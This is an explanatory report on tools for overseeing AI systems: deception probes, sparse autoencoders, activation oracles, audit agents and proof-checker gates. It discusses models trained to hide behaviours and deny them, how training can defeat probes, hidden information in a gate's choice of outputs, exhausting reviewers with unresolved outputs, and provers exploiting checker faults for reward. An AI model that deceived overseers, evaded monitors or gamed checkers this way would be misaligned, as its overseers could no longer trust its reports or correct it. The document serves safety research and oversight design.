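The score s is the total before σ is applied, and y is +1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. A score of 1 has a penalty of 0.31 if the example is deceptive and 1.31 if honest. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes can detect sabotage, the language model stays frozen during training and only the probe's weights change. A simpler method sets w to the average activations for deceptive examples minus the average for honest ones.

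With either method, the probe may learn some difference between the two sets of examples other than deception. If a language model supplied the labels, the probe can also reproduce that model's mistakes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to find out how much a probe could achieve by memorising. Suppose a probe should identify parts of speech from a language model's activations. It could simply memorise that "walk" is a verb, without using anything the model has worked out about the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build a control task for this case:

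1. Give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech.
2. Label every occurrence of the word in the text with it.

Researchers then train a second probe on the random labels and calculate:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task has a selectivity of 35 percentage points. If it scored 93% on the control task, its selectivity would be only 2 points, and the 95% would be poor evidence that the activations contain information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at identifying parts of speech, which is a good reason to keep probes simple.

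A control has to rule out the specific shortcut people are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would lead a model to the right answer when patched in. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, which shows that they detected more than position.

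Control tasks can also mislead. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% accuracy on random labels, only about 20 points below its result on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One reason is that activations usually contain information about which word the model is reading, and a probe can use this to look up random labels too.

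Even a selective probe may detect information that the model never uses. Patching can test for this, but it takes a separate experiment.

### Deception probes on new data

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and values below 0.5 mean that the probe tends to rank examples the wrong way round. Results for deception and truth probes vary a lot:

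| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception that was not in the training data | 0.96 to 0.999 |
| New subject areas, after further training of the language model | 0.376 on average |
| Deception in response to a prompt | 0.374 |
| New writing styles, after adding more styles to the probe's training data | 0.979 to 0.983 |
| False claims by AI agents that use tools | 0.979 |

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites the first three results. The best of these comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. The 0.376 is an average over four models after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some of its answers. The probe stopped working even though the rewards were unrelated to it.

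The paper's experiments suggest one reason for such failures. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the one it is about to give, so a probe can learn to detect either. A probe that learns to detect the coming answer will rate the model's lies as true. Probes trained only on honest contexts scored near zero when the model lied, while probes trained on both honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The activations still contained the truth, but training on honest examples alone had not produced probes that detected it.

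Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also traces failures to narrow training data. Kumar tested Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. With standard training data, probes seemed to get worse as the models got larger. Adding examples in more writing styles restored nearly perfect results on unseen styles for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model. This is encouraging because better data is easier to obtain than a new kind of instrument. But this solution requires people to know which kinds of variation matter, and an AI system may find one they left out.

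The label can be ambiguous. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on role-play, in which a model speaks as a character who asserts false things. All eight were linear and differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on simple true and false statements about cities and translations. A probe like this may react to a false statement in a play the same way it reacts to a lie, although nobody has been deceived. Some developers had presented their probes as deception detectors, though the training data mostly taught the probes to detect lies.

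### Base rates and false alarms

A high AUROC can hide a large number of false alarms when bad outputs are rare. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 is bad, and that a probe detects 95% of bad outputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. In a million outputs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

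Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about 840 hours. If the surrounding software blocked every output that caused an alarm, it would block more than 100 good outputs for each bad one.

The same probe would still be very useful to human reviewers. They would find 95 bad outputs among the 10,094 it flags, compared with an expected one in a random sample of the same size. The probe's weakness is that people have to do the final check, and do it carefully even though nearly every alarm is false.

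Real probes may do worse than this example. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting false claims by Gemini agents. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 2% of neutral turns (single steps in an agent's work), the probe detected 56.8% of the runs that contained false claims. At 1%, it detected 18.9%. False alarms also add up over the many turns in a run. If errors on different turns were independent, a 1% rate would cause at least one false alarm in about 18% of honest 20-turn runs.

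The activations in this test came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which processed records of the Gemini agents' work. The test therefore shows that one model's activations can help detect another model's false claims, but not that the probe detected the intentions of the agents that made them.

A second probe could remove most false alarms if its errors were independent of the first probe's. In the example above, if it also had the same error rates, both probes would flag 90 bad outputs and about 100 good ones. But probes trained on the same examples are likely to make many of the same mistakes, as separately written proof checkers sometimes do.

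### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only what somebody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. It rewrites activations as a combination of features from a large dictionary, only a few of which are active at a time. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes the two steps, which in simplified notation are:

z = ReLU(E × (x − c) + b)

x̂ = D × z + c

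The encoder E turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths, z. The decoder D uses them to produce x̂, an approximation of the original activations. The constants b and c adjust the results. There are more features than activations, so the training has to force most of the strengths to zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, discuss the usual way of doing this, which is to add a penalty for the total strength of the features:

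loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first term measures the approximation error, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The version in *Beyond Black Boxes* has no penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

This training needs no labels, but it has no correct answer to train towards. Suppose that a layer has two activations, both equal to 3. One dictionary could describe them with two features of strength 3, one for each activation. Another could use a single feature that points diagonally between the two, with a strength of about 4.2. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty is lower for the second because its total strength is 4.2 rather than 6, even though the network may be using two separate concepts.

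Researchers also have to find out what each feature means. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so they usually give a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask it to describe the feature. They then ask a language model to predict from the description where the feature will be active, and the feature gets a high interpretability score if the prediction is good. The description and the score therefore both depend on a language model's trained dispositions.

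Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores show that an SAE has found something a network learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized parameters. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then wrote and tested descriptions of 100 features sampled from each SAE. The scores for the trained and random networks were similar, particularly for the larger models. As a control, they also fed a trained network random noise in place of its usual representations of words. The scores fell to about chance, which shows that they measure something, though not learned computation.

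A random network can still preserve some of the structure of its input. For example, a feature may respond only to the word "the", which makes the feature easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. An SAE's features may therefore be meaningful in a trained network, but a high interpretability score alone does not show that they are.

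In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, some with unfamiliar wording meant to get around the model's refusals. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples, and probes with about 20 features fitted them but did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new data. A linear probe trained on the SAE's approximation of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the approximation had lost useful information.

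The team had expected SAEs to do better on new data, because a probe with a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to learn a misleading pattern. After this and other negative results, the team made SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also compared SAE probes with simpler methods on many datasets and found that the simpler methods did better on average.

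SAEs helped Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests detected question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, and the correction also helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults without SAEs, so the advantage of SAEs may be small. But people could check the question-mark explanation by looking at the data, without trusting the SAE.

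### Language models that describe activations

A more flexible approach is to give activations to a language model and ask questions about them. In 2024, Pan and colleagues called this task LatentQA and trained models to do it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended the method to a wider range of questions. A question to one of their oracles might be "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder for each activation vector (a list of activations from one point in the other model). The software then adds the vector to the oracle's own activations at that placeholder:

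h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here v is the vector from the model being examined, and h is the oracle's own vector. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding the two, so that vectors from different sources have a similar influence.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|
| What instructions did the model receive? | Generated conversations with known instructions |
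| Is the statement true, or the review positive? | Seven existing datasets with labels |
| Which words came before or after these activations? | The text itself |

The next tests used models with secrets. Some of these models had learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. For models that followed a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles had never seen activations from models with this extra training, so they had not memorised the secrets.

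One worry was that an oracle might only reconstruct the text that the other model had read. To test this, the researchers taught models facts about invented people and then gave each model only a person's name. The oracles for three open-weight models correctly answered about 14% of questions about these people, such as their favourite food, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The correct answers could not have come from the text, but most answers were wrong.

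Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess incorrectly, do not learn to express uncertainty, and do not explain how they reach an answer. Each oracle also starts as a copy of the language model whose activations it reads, taken before any later training of that model, so it may inherit any tendency the original model has to mislead people.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a later method, natural-language autoencoders, in which one part turns activations into text and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. Comparing the reconstruction with the original activations provides a check that an ordinary oracle lacks. But a close match shows only that the text carries information the second part can use, not that the words mean what a human reader would take them to mean. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that describe activations in free text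 can invent details with no basis in the activations.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether such instruments help an AI agent investigate other models. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right:

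| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus attempts to steer activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool did not read activations. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, instruments that read or changed activations had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. Activation oracles were among the best of these instruments, while SAEs provided little benefit. On models that had learned from example conversations, the same instruments made almost no difference on average.

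Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use because it rarely called the tool, could not separate the signal from the noise, or drew no conclusion from what it found. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable one might do better. But the result shows that a sound tool is not enough if an AI agent has to interpret its output, because somebody then has to oversee the agent.

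### When each instrument could end the regress

The argument for using a small probe as the end point of oversight is that it has no aims once its weights are fixed, and that people can repeat its readings and measure its errors on known cases. They need to measure the errors only once for each version of the language model, which is an advantage over an AI assistant.

The main objection to trusting a probe is that it gives no evidence for any particular score. A proof kernel checks every step of a proof, while confidence in a probe comes from how well its earlier scores matched their labels. Those labels are especially doubtful for deception. Verified cases of models deceiving people on their own initiative are scarce, so researchers instruct or train models to lie, and a probe may learn to recognise only that kind of lie. This objection is decisive if a low score would be the only reason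 to trust an output, but much weaker if the score only helps people choose what to read first.

Gradients and patching meet the conditions for a stopping point on one narrow question: how a given change to a network's activations affects its output. The overseer needs access to the real network and a correct copy of the calculation. Interpreting the change in output still requires judgment, and the network may have a bad plan even if the overseer finds no sign of one.

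A linear probe could be a stopping point when a known error rate is good enough for the decision, provided that its weights stay fixed, people can confirm the labels, and the test cases resemble the outputs it will monitor. Testing for rare errors takes a lot of data. If a probe raises no false alarms on 30,000 independent harmless examples, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is still about 1 in 10,000. The overseer has to repeat these tests whenever the language model changes. Training a model against any interpretability instrument can make its readings unreliable, because the training can suppress the signal the instrument detects while leaving the behaviour in place.

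SAEs do not currently meet these conditions, though they can suggest what to investigate. A single feature could serve as a probe if people tested it as strictly as any other probe and did not rely on its label. An explanation based on features could be more trustworthy if it led to a compact proof.

A language model that describes activations cannot be an end point of oversight, because its answers depend on trained dispositions that nobody can inspect. It can still help if people can confirm what it reports without trusting it. For example, if it names a model's secret word, an overseer can look for the word in that model's training records. A report that the model has no secret can't be checked this way, because it gives the overseer nothing to look up.

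## How much oversight these tools can carry

Proof and certificate checkers give the most reliable verdicts of the tools described so far, but they can only check work that somebody has specified. How much they reduce an overseer's workload therefore depends on how much of the work people can specify and what happens to the rest.

### A gate that rejects bad work

Ashby's law applies to a controller that needs different remedies for different faults, like the earlier reviewer who knew 16 repairs but faced 1,024 possible faults. A gate either releases an output or rejects it. A gate that recognises all 1,024 faults needs only one response to them, because rejection always means that nobody runs the software. The law therefore does not show that a gate needs as much variety as the system it guards.

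A gate removes the need for many remedies, but someone still has to define what it should reject. The definition can be short and still exclude every wrong output, including ones nobody has imagined, as the strictest of the three sorting specifications does. A gate that used either of the weaker two would release wrong outputs.

Rejecting outputs also reduces the amount of useful work an AI system delivers. If one output in 20 meets the specification, the system has to produce 20 on average for each one released, which is practical when machines do both the producing and the checking. If no output meets it, people must do the work themselves or go without. An untrusted AI system can search for the right repair among the 1,024 because the gate checks the result. The main advantage of a gate is that such a system can supply the variety Ashby's law requires.

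Some systems cannot safely stop when a gate rejects an action. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of proof-based AI safety, describes a design in which a simple backup controller takes over from a more capable one. Suppose a car moves 15 metres at each step, needs 40 metres to brake, and is 60 metres from an obstacle. After one step it can still stop, but after two it can't, so the backup must take over after the first. The verifier only has to show that the backup can still recover, which is easier than proving that everything the capable controller might do is safe.

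Even a perfect gate lets the AI system choose among the outputs that pass. If 1,024 outputs would pass, the choice can carry 10 bits of hidden information. The same defence proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so that the system can only give that answer or decline, a choice that can carry only one bit. This works for sorting a list of numbers, but usually not for writing a program, because many programs can meet the same specification.

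### An estimate of the saving

Suppose that people can specify a share f of an AI system's outputs, and that reviewing a specification takes a fraction s of the effort of reviewing the output itself. Unspecified outputs still need full review. Human effort then falls by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f × s)

| Share specified (f) | Saving if s = 1/16 | Saving if reviewing specifications took no effort |
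|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.7 | 2.9 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.9 | 6.4 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 16 times | No limit |

The share that people cannot specify limits the saving. At f = 0.4, even specifications that took no effort to review would raise the saving only from 1.6 to 1.7. Under Amdahl's law in computer engineering, the part of a task that nobody can speed up likewise limits the gain from speeding up the rest.

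These savings have to be weighed against the growth in AI-assisted work. In the open-source AI projects described earlier, submitted code grew to a median of about 2.8 times its early 2024 level. With s = 1/16, people would have to specify about 69% of that work to keep their total effort constant.

The estimate assumes that every output takes the same effort to review. If people could specify nine outputs in ten, but the remaining tenth took half of all review time, total review time would fall by a factor of 1.9 instead of 6.4. Such an imbalance is quite likely, since work that is hard to specify is often hard to judge. The formula also leaves out the effort of writing the specifications.

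A value of 1/16 for s is plausible in good conditions. In the zero-trust project, a person had to read only about one line in 26. But a line of specification takes longer to read than a line of ordinary code, and the project relied on code that no person had reviewed. The value of f is much harder to estimate. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* rightly asked what fraction of economically valuable work people could formally verify.

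### What AI systems can verify today

AI agents can now do most of the formal work for short programs. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three agents on CLEVER, the benchmark in which a model must write a specification equivalent to one it has not seen. The agents also had to write a program and prove it correct.

| Test | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
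| Original evaluation in 2025 | 1 of 161 problems |
| Best agent in 2026, by the same rules | 59 of 161 |
| Best agent in 2026, counting only problems with sound premises | 96.2% |

The last two results differ so much mainly because the benchmark was faulty. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of these findings. Another 13 problems had descriptions that could reasonably be read in more than one way. The 96.2% is less certain than the other results because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected the strongest agent's work.

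Sosso and colleagues also asked that agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, to write a specification for every reasonable reading of each of 105 problems. It produced 290 specifications, only 15 of which were equivalent to the reference. A model can list possible meanings of a request, but the person who made it has to say which one they intended.

Larger systems are usually verified only in part. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, summarising an Ars Technica report, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify some of the messaging system Signal's cryptographic guarantees in four weeks. The agents found no new faults and correctly failed to verify old versions with known faults. The work did not cover the whole app. Cade Metz of The New York Times reports that several companies are building AI systems to verify software in Lean, but points out that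 someone must first specify how each application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, describes a more ambitious project. In five weeks, Hickey directed a small group of Claude agents that produced application code, a verified compiler and the design of a processor. He did not review any of the proofs. But Lean's kernel checks only the first of the links between the specification and the chip:

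| Link | How it was checked |
|---|---|
| From the specification to the generated design | Lean kernel |
| From the generated design to the hardware code that the tools read | SAT-based comparison |
| Synthesis, which turns hardware code into a circuit | A test circuit that compares two versions |
| From the hardware code to the finished circuit | SAT-based comparison |
| From the circuit to a physical chip | Not yet possible, because delivery is due in May 2027 |

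The first version submitted for manufacture had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Only 288 of them, or 32%, came from designs that the kernel had checked. Agents wrote the hardware code for the other 614. Hickey states these limits clearly. The project is still impressive for one person, but he is an expert in formal methods, and others might not manage the same.

His claim that the kernel made it "structurally impossible" to record an incorrect proof is too strong. The project ran from 6 July to 11 August 2026, when Lean's kernel had several soundness bugs. There is no sign that his agents exploited one, but the claim needs rechecking with a repaired kernel.

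Hickey also measured his own time over 117 hours near the end. He was engaged for about 37 of them, while the agents added almost 57,000 lines of Lean. To make specifications easier to review, the agents restated them in simpler terms, and the kernel checked that each specification implied its restatement. For a sorting program, a restatement might be that sorting 3, 1, 3 gives 1, 3, 3. A reader can rely on the restatement without understanding the full specification, but must still notice if it leaves out something important.

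### The case for proof-based AI safety

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to the effects of AI on the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot produce dangerous pathogens.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts what an AI system's output would cause, a safety specification states which results are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both. In simplified form, the verifier has to prove:

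P(harm, given the output and model m) ≤ ε, for every model m in M

Here M is a set of models that should include the true behaviour of the world, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts and tomorrow's demand will be between 70 and 90. The verifier can approve a plan that adds 8 megawatts, because the total stays within the limit for every possible demand. It must reject a plan that adds 15, even though that plan would be safe on most days. The model is sound but not exact, like the range analysis of a program.

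Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified its onboard software, but no proof covered the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

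Defenders reply that a model can be useful without describing everything, and that a monitor can switch to a backup if events differ from the model's predictions. Agustin Martinez Suñe adds that, contrary to Dickson's claim, the proposal does not promise a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. These replies correct an exaggeration in Dickson's argument, but his main point still holds. In the power example, the approved plan overloads the line if demand rises to 95 megawatts, even though the proof contains no mistake.

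The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the estimated 36 trillion cells of a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a sound check could be narrower, testing only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell and rejecting any virus for which it cannot rule that out. Such a check would also block some useful gene therapies.

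Answering the narrower question doesn't require simulating the whole body, but someone would still have to establish that the model of proteins and cells leaves nothing out. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that a proposal of this kind would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that such approximations are feasible "risible". The critics are more convincing, because nobody has shown that enough useful work would pass a check against a sound model of this kind.

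Dickson was less accurate about how soon AI would help. He accepted that AI would probably get better at proving theorems, but expected major help with proof-based safety only from superintelligence, if at all. AI agents already do much of the work of verifying software. But he was thinking mainly of modelling the physical world and measuring its current state, where there is no comparable success.

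His last objection is that people cannot tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in a proof. Defenders propose cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Proof-carrying code already solves the problem for software that people run themselves. The problem is much harder to solve for a chatbot on a company's servers, because users can't inspect what is running.

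### What happened to ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing some of these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. It also aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

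Both aims have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped funding specialised AI models because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the necessary skills. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then cancelled the planned second phase of work on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

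The move towards software fits Dickson's view of where proofs work best. But ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to a failure to model physical systems, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether the original plan could have worked.

The remaining disagreement is largely about scope. The defence says guaranteed safety is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on how individual people act, but suits power grids, supply chains and critical software. The two sides are close on this narrower claim, since Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to build verified software, though not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

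### When a checker's verdict becomes a reward

A proof checker can also supply the rewards when an AI system is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes the kinds of attempt that earn rewards more likely. Checkers are attractive for this because they can judge huge numbers of attempts automatically. But a proof that exploits a fault in the checker earns the same reward as a valid one.

Suppose a model exploits a fault once in every 10,000 attempts and uses honest methods in the rest. Honest methods succeed 10% of the time, and the exploit always succeeds. If each round of training multiplies each method's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%, the exploit's share reaches about 50% after four rounds and 91% after five. Real training is more complicated, but an exploit that works on every problem has the same advantage. Training rewards exploiting a weak specification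 in the same way.

ARIA argues that a trusted kernel's feedback is much harder to "reward hack" than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. This is true for a program that memorises the answers to its tests, but requiring a proof does not help if the kernel is unsound or the specification is too weak.

In 2025, after an AI prover had exploited a fault in a proof-checking setup, GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, warned that training rewards such faults without telling anyone about them. The discussion, among Lean users, produced several proposals:

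| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Developers include statements they know to be false; if the checker accepts a proof of one, it has a fault | The model may exploit the fault only on statements that look plausible |
| Opposite statements | Developers include a statement and its negation; if the checker accepts both, it has a fault | The model may not find proofs of both |
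| A second judge | Another model reads the proof without using the checker and estimates whether it is valid | The judge makes mistakes of its own |
| Stricter final checks | Training uses a fast checker, but final results must pass slower and more thorough checks | The same fault may get past both |

If developers discard every model that these traps catch, they may select models that avoid the traps rather than models that don't cheat. When a trap catches a model, developers should therefore repair the checker as well as replace the model.

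The second judge needs an incentive to report its estimates honestly. A proper scoring rule provides one by making the expected penalty lowest for an honest report. For example, the penalty can be (q − r)², where q is the reported probability that a proof is valid, and r is 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. If the judge's actual estimate is 70%, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The rule only works when somebody can find out later whether the proof was valid, because a judge scored against the faulty checker's verdicts learns to agree with the checker.

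GasStationManager tried the idea with two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Both noticed the gap in a bad proof, but both rejected a proof that had passed the checkers. Newer models should do better, but a second judge still relies on trained dispositions, so its warnings are more useful than its approvals. Stricter final checks are the strongest of these safeguards if the checker that decides what to release never supplies rewards during training. Otherwise, training gives the model practice at getting past that checker.

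### The judgments that remain

Even a perfect checker would leave some judgments to people. For some of these, no formal specification could ever settle the matter, while for others people have not yet written a good one:

| Judgment | Can a proof settle it? | What tools can do |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes and values | No, in principle | Show what follows from a stated purpose and find contradictions |
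| Relevance | Often, once people specify what would count as an answer | Check that a result matches the specification |
| Facts about the world | No, in principle, but people can test them | Check signatures, records and measurements |
| Long-run consequences | Only within a model of the world | Prove limits over a stated period |
| Acceptable risk | No, in principle | Check whether a calculated risk is below a chosen limit |

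A purpose can be written as a formula, but someone then has to decide whether the formula expresses what people want. A second formula could not settle this, because someone would have to judge that formula too. In the end people have to decide, and they may disagree. They also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. A verifier can prove that the probability of harm is below one in a million according to a model, but not that one in a million is low enough. Ammann therefore wants the people affected to deliberate over such limits.

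More often, relevance can't be checked only because nobody has specified it. If a company repeatedly asks for the same kind of report, it can specify what the report must contain, and a program can check this each time. But when a question is new, people may not know what they wanted until they see an answer, as in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem.

Proofs can't establish facts about the world without factual assumptions, but measurements can support those assumptions with known error rates. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems deliver a proof with each decision, for example that a tax calculation applies the published rules to signed documents. The proofs would not cover free prose or the authenticity of the inputs. A calculation with a valid proof could therefore give the wrong tax if someone had signed a false statement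 of income.

Long-run consequences are hard to guarantee because the facts are uncertain and the model is incomplete. Better models may allow useful guarantees over longer periods for a closed system such as a warehouse, but people will react to a new law or technology in ways that no current model includes. Limits from computability theory, such as Rice's theorem, still allow proofs about particular programs, though some writers make the stronger claim that computability theory makes it impossible to guarantee the safety of advanced AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), disputes popular accounts of one such impossibility result.

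### Why "unresolved" must be an allowed verdict

A checking system that can only output "safe" or "unsafe" has to misreport some cases. A solver may run out of time, a correct answer may have no certificate of practical length, or the question may have no specification. Counting these cases as safe makes the system unsound. Counting them as unsafe wrongly implies that someone found a fault, and encourages people to weaken the specification until the work passes.

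A third verdict, "unresolved", marks the outputs that need human judgment, but using it saves less effort. With f = 0.9 and s = 1/16, checkers reduce human effort by a factor of 6.4. If a tenth of the specified outputs remain unresolved and need full review, the factor drops to about 4.1.

An AI system could also produce many unresolved outputs, by accident or to exhaust its reviewers. The gate should therefore hold these outputs back by default, and a person who releases one should record the reason. Where delay is dangerous, as in a hospital or on a power grid, people need to choose a safe fallback before the system starts work.
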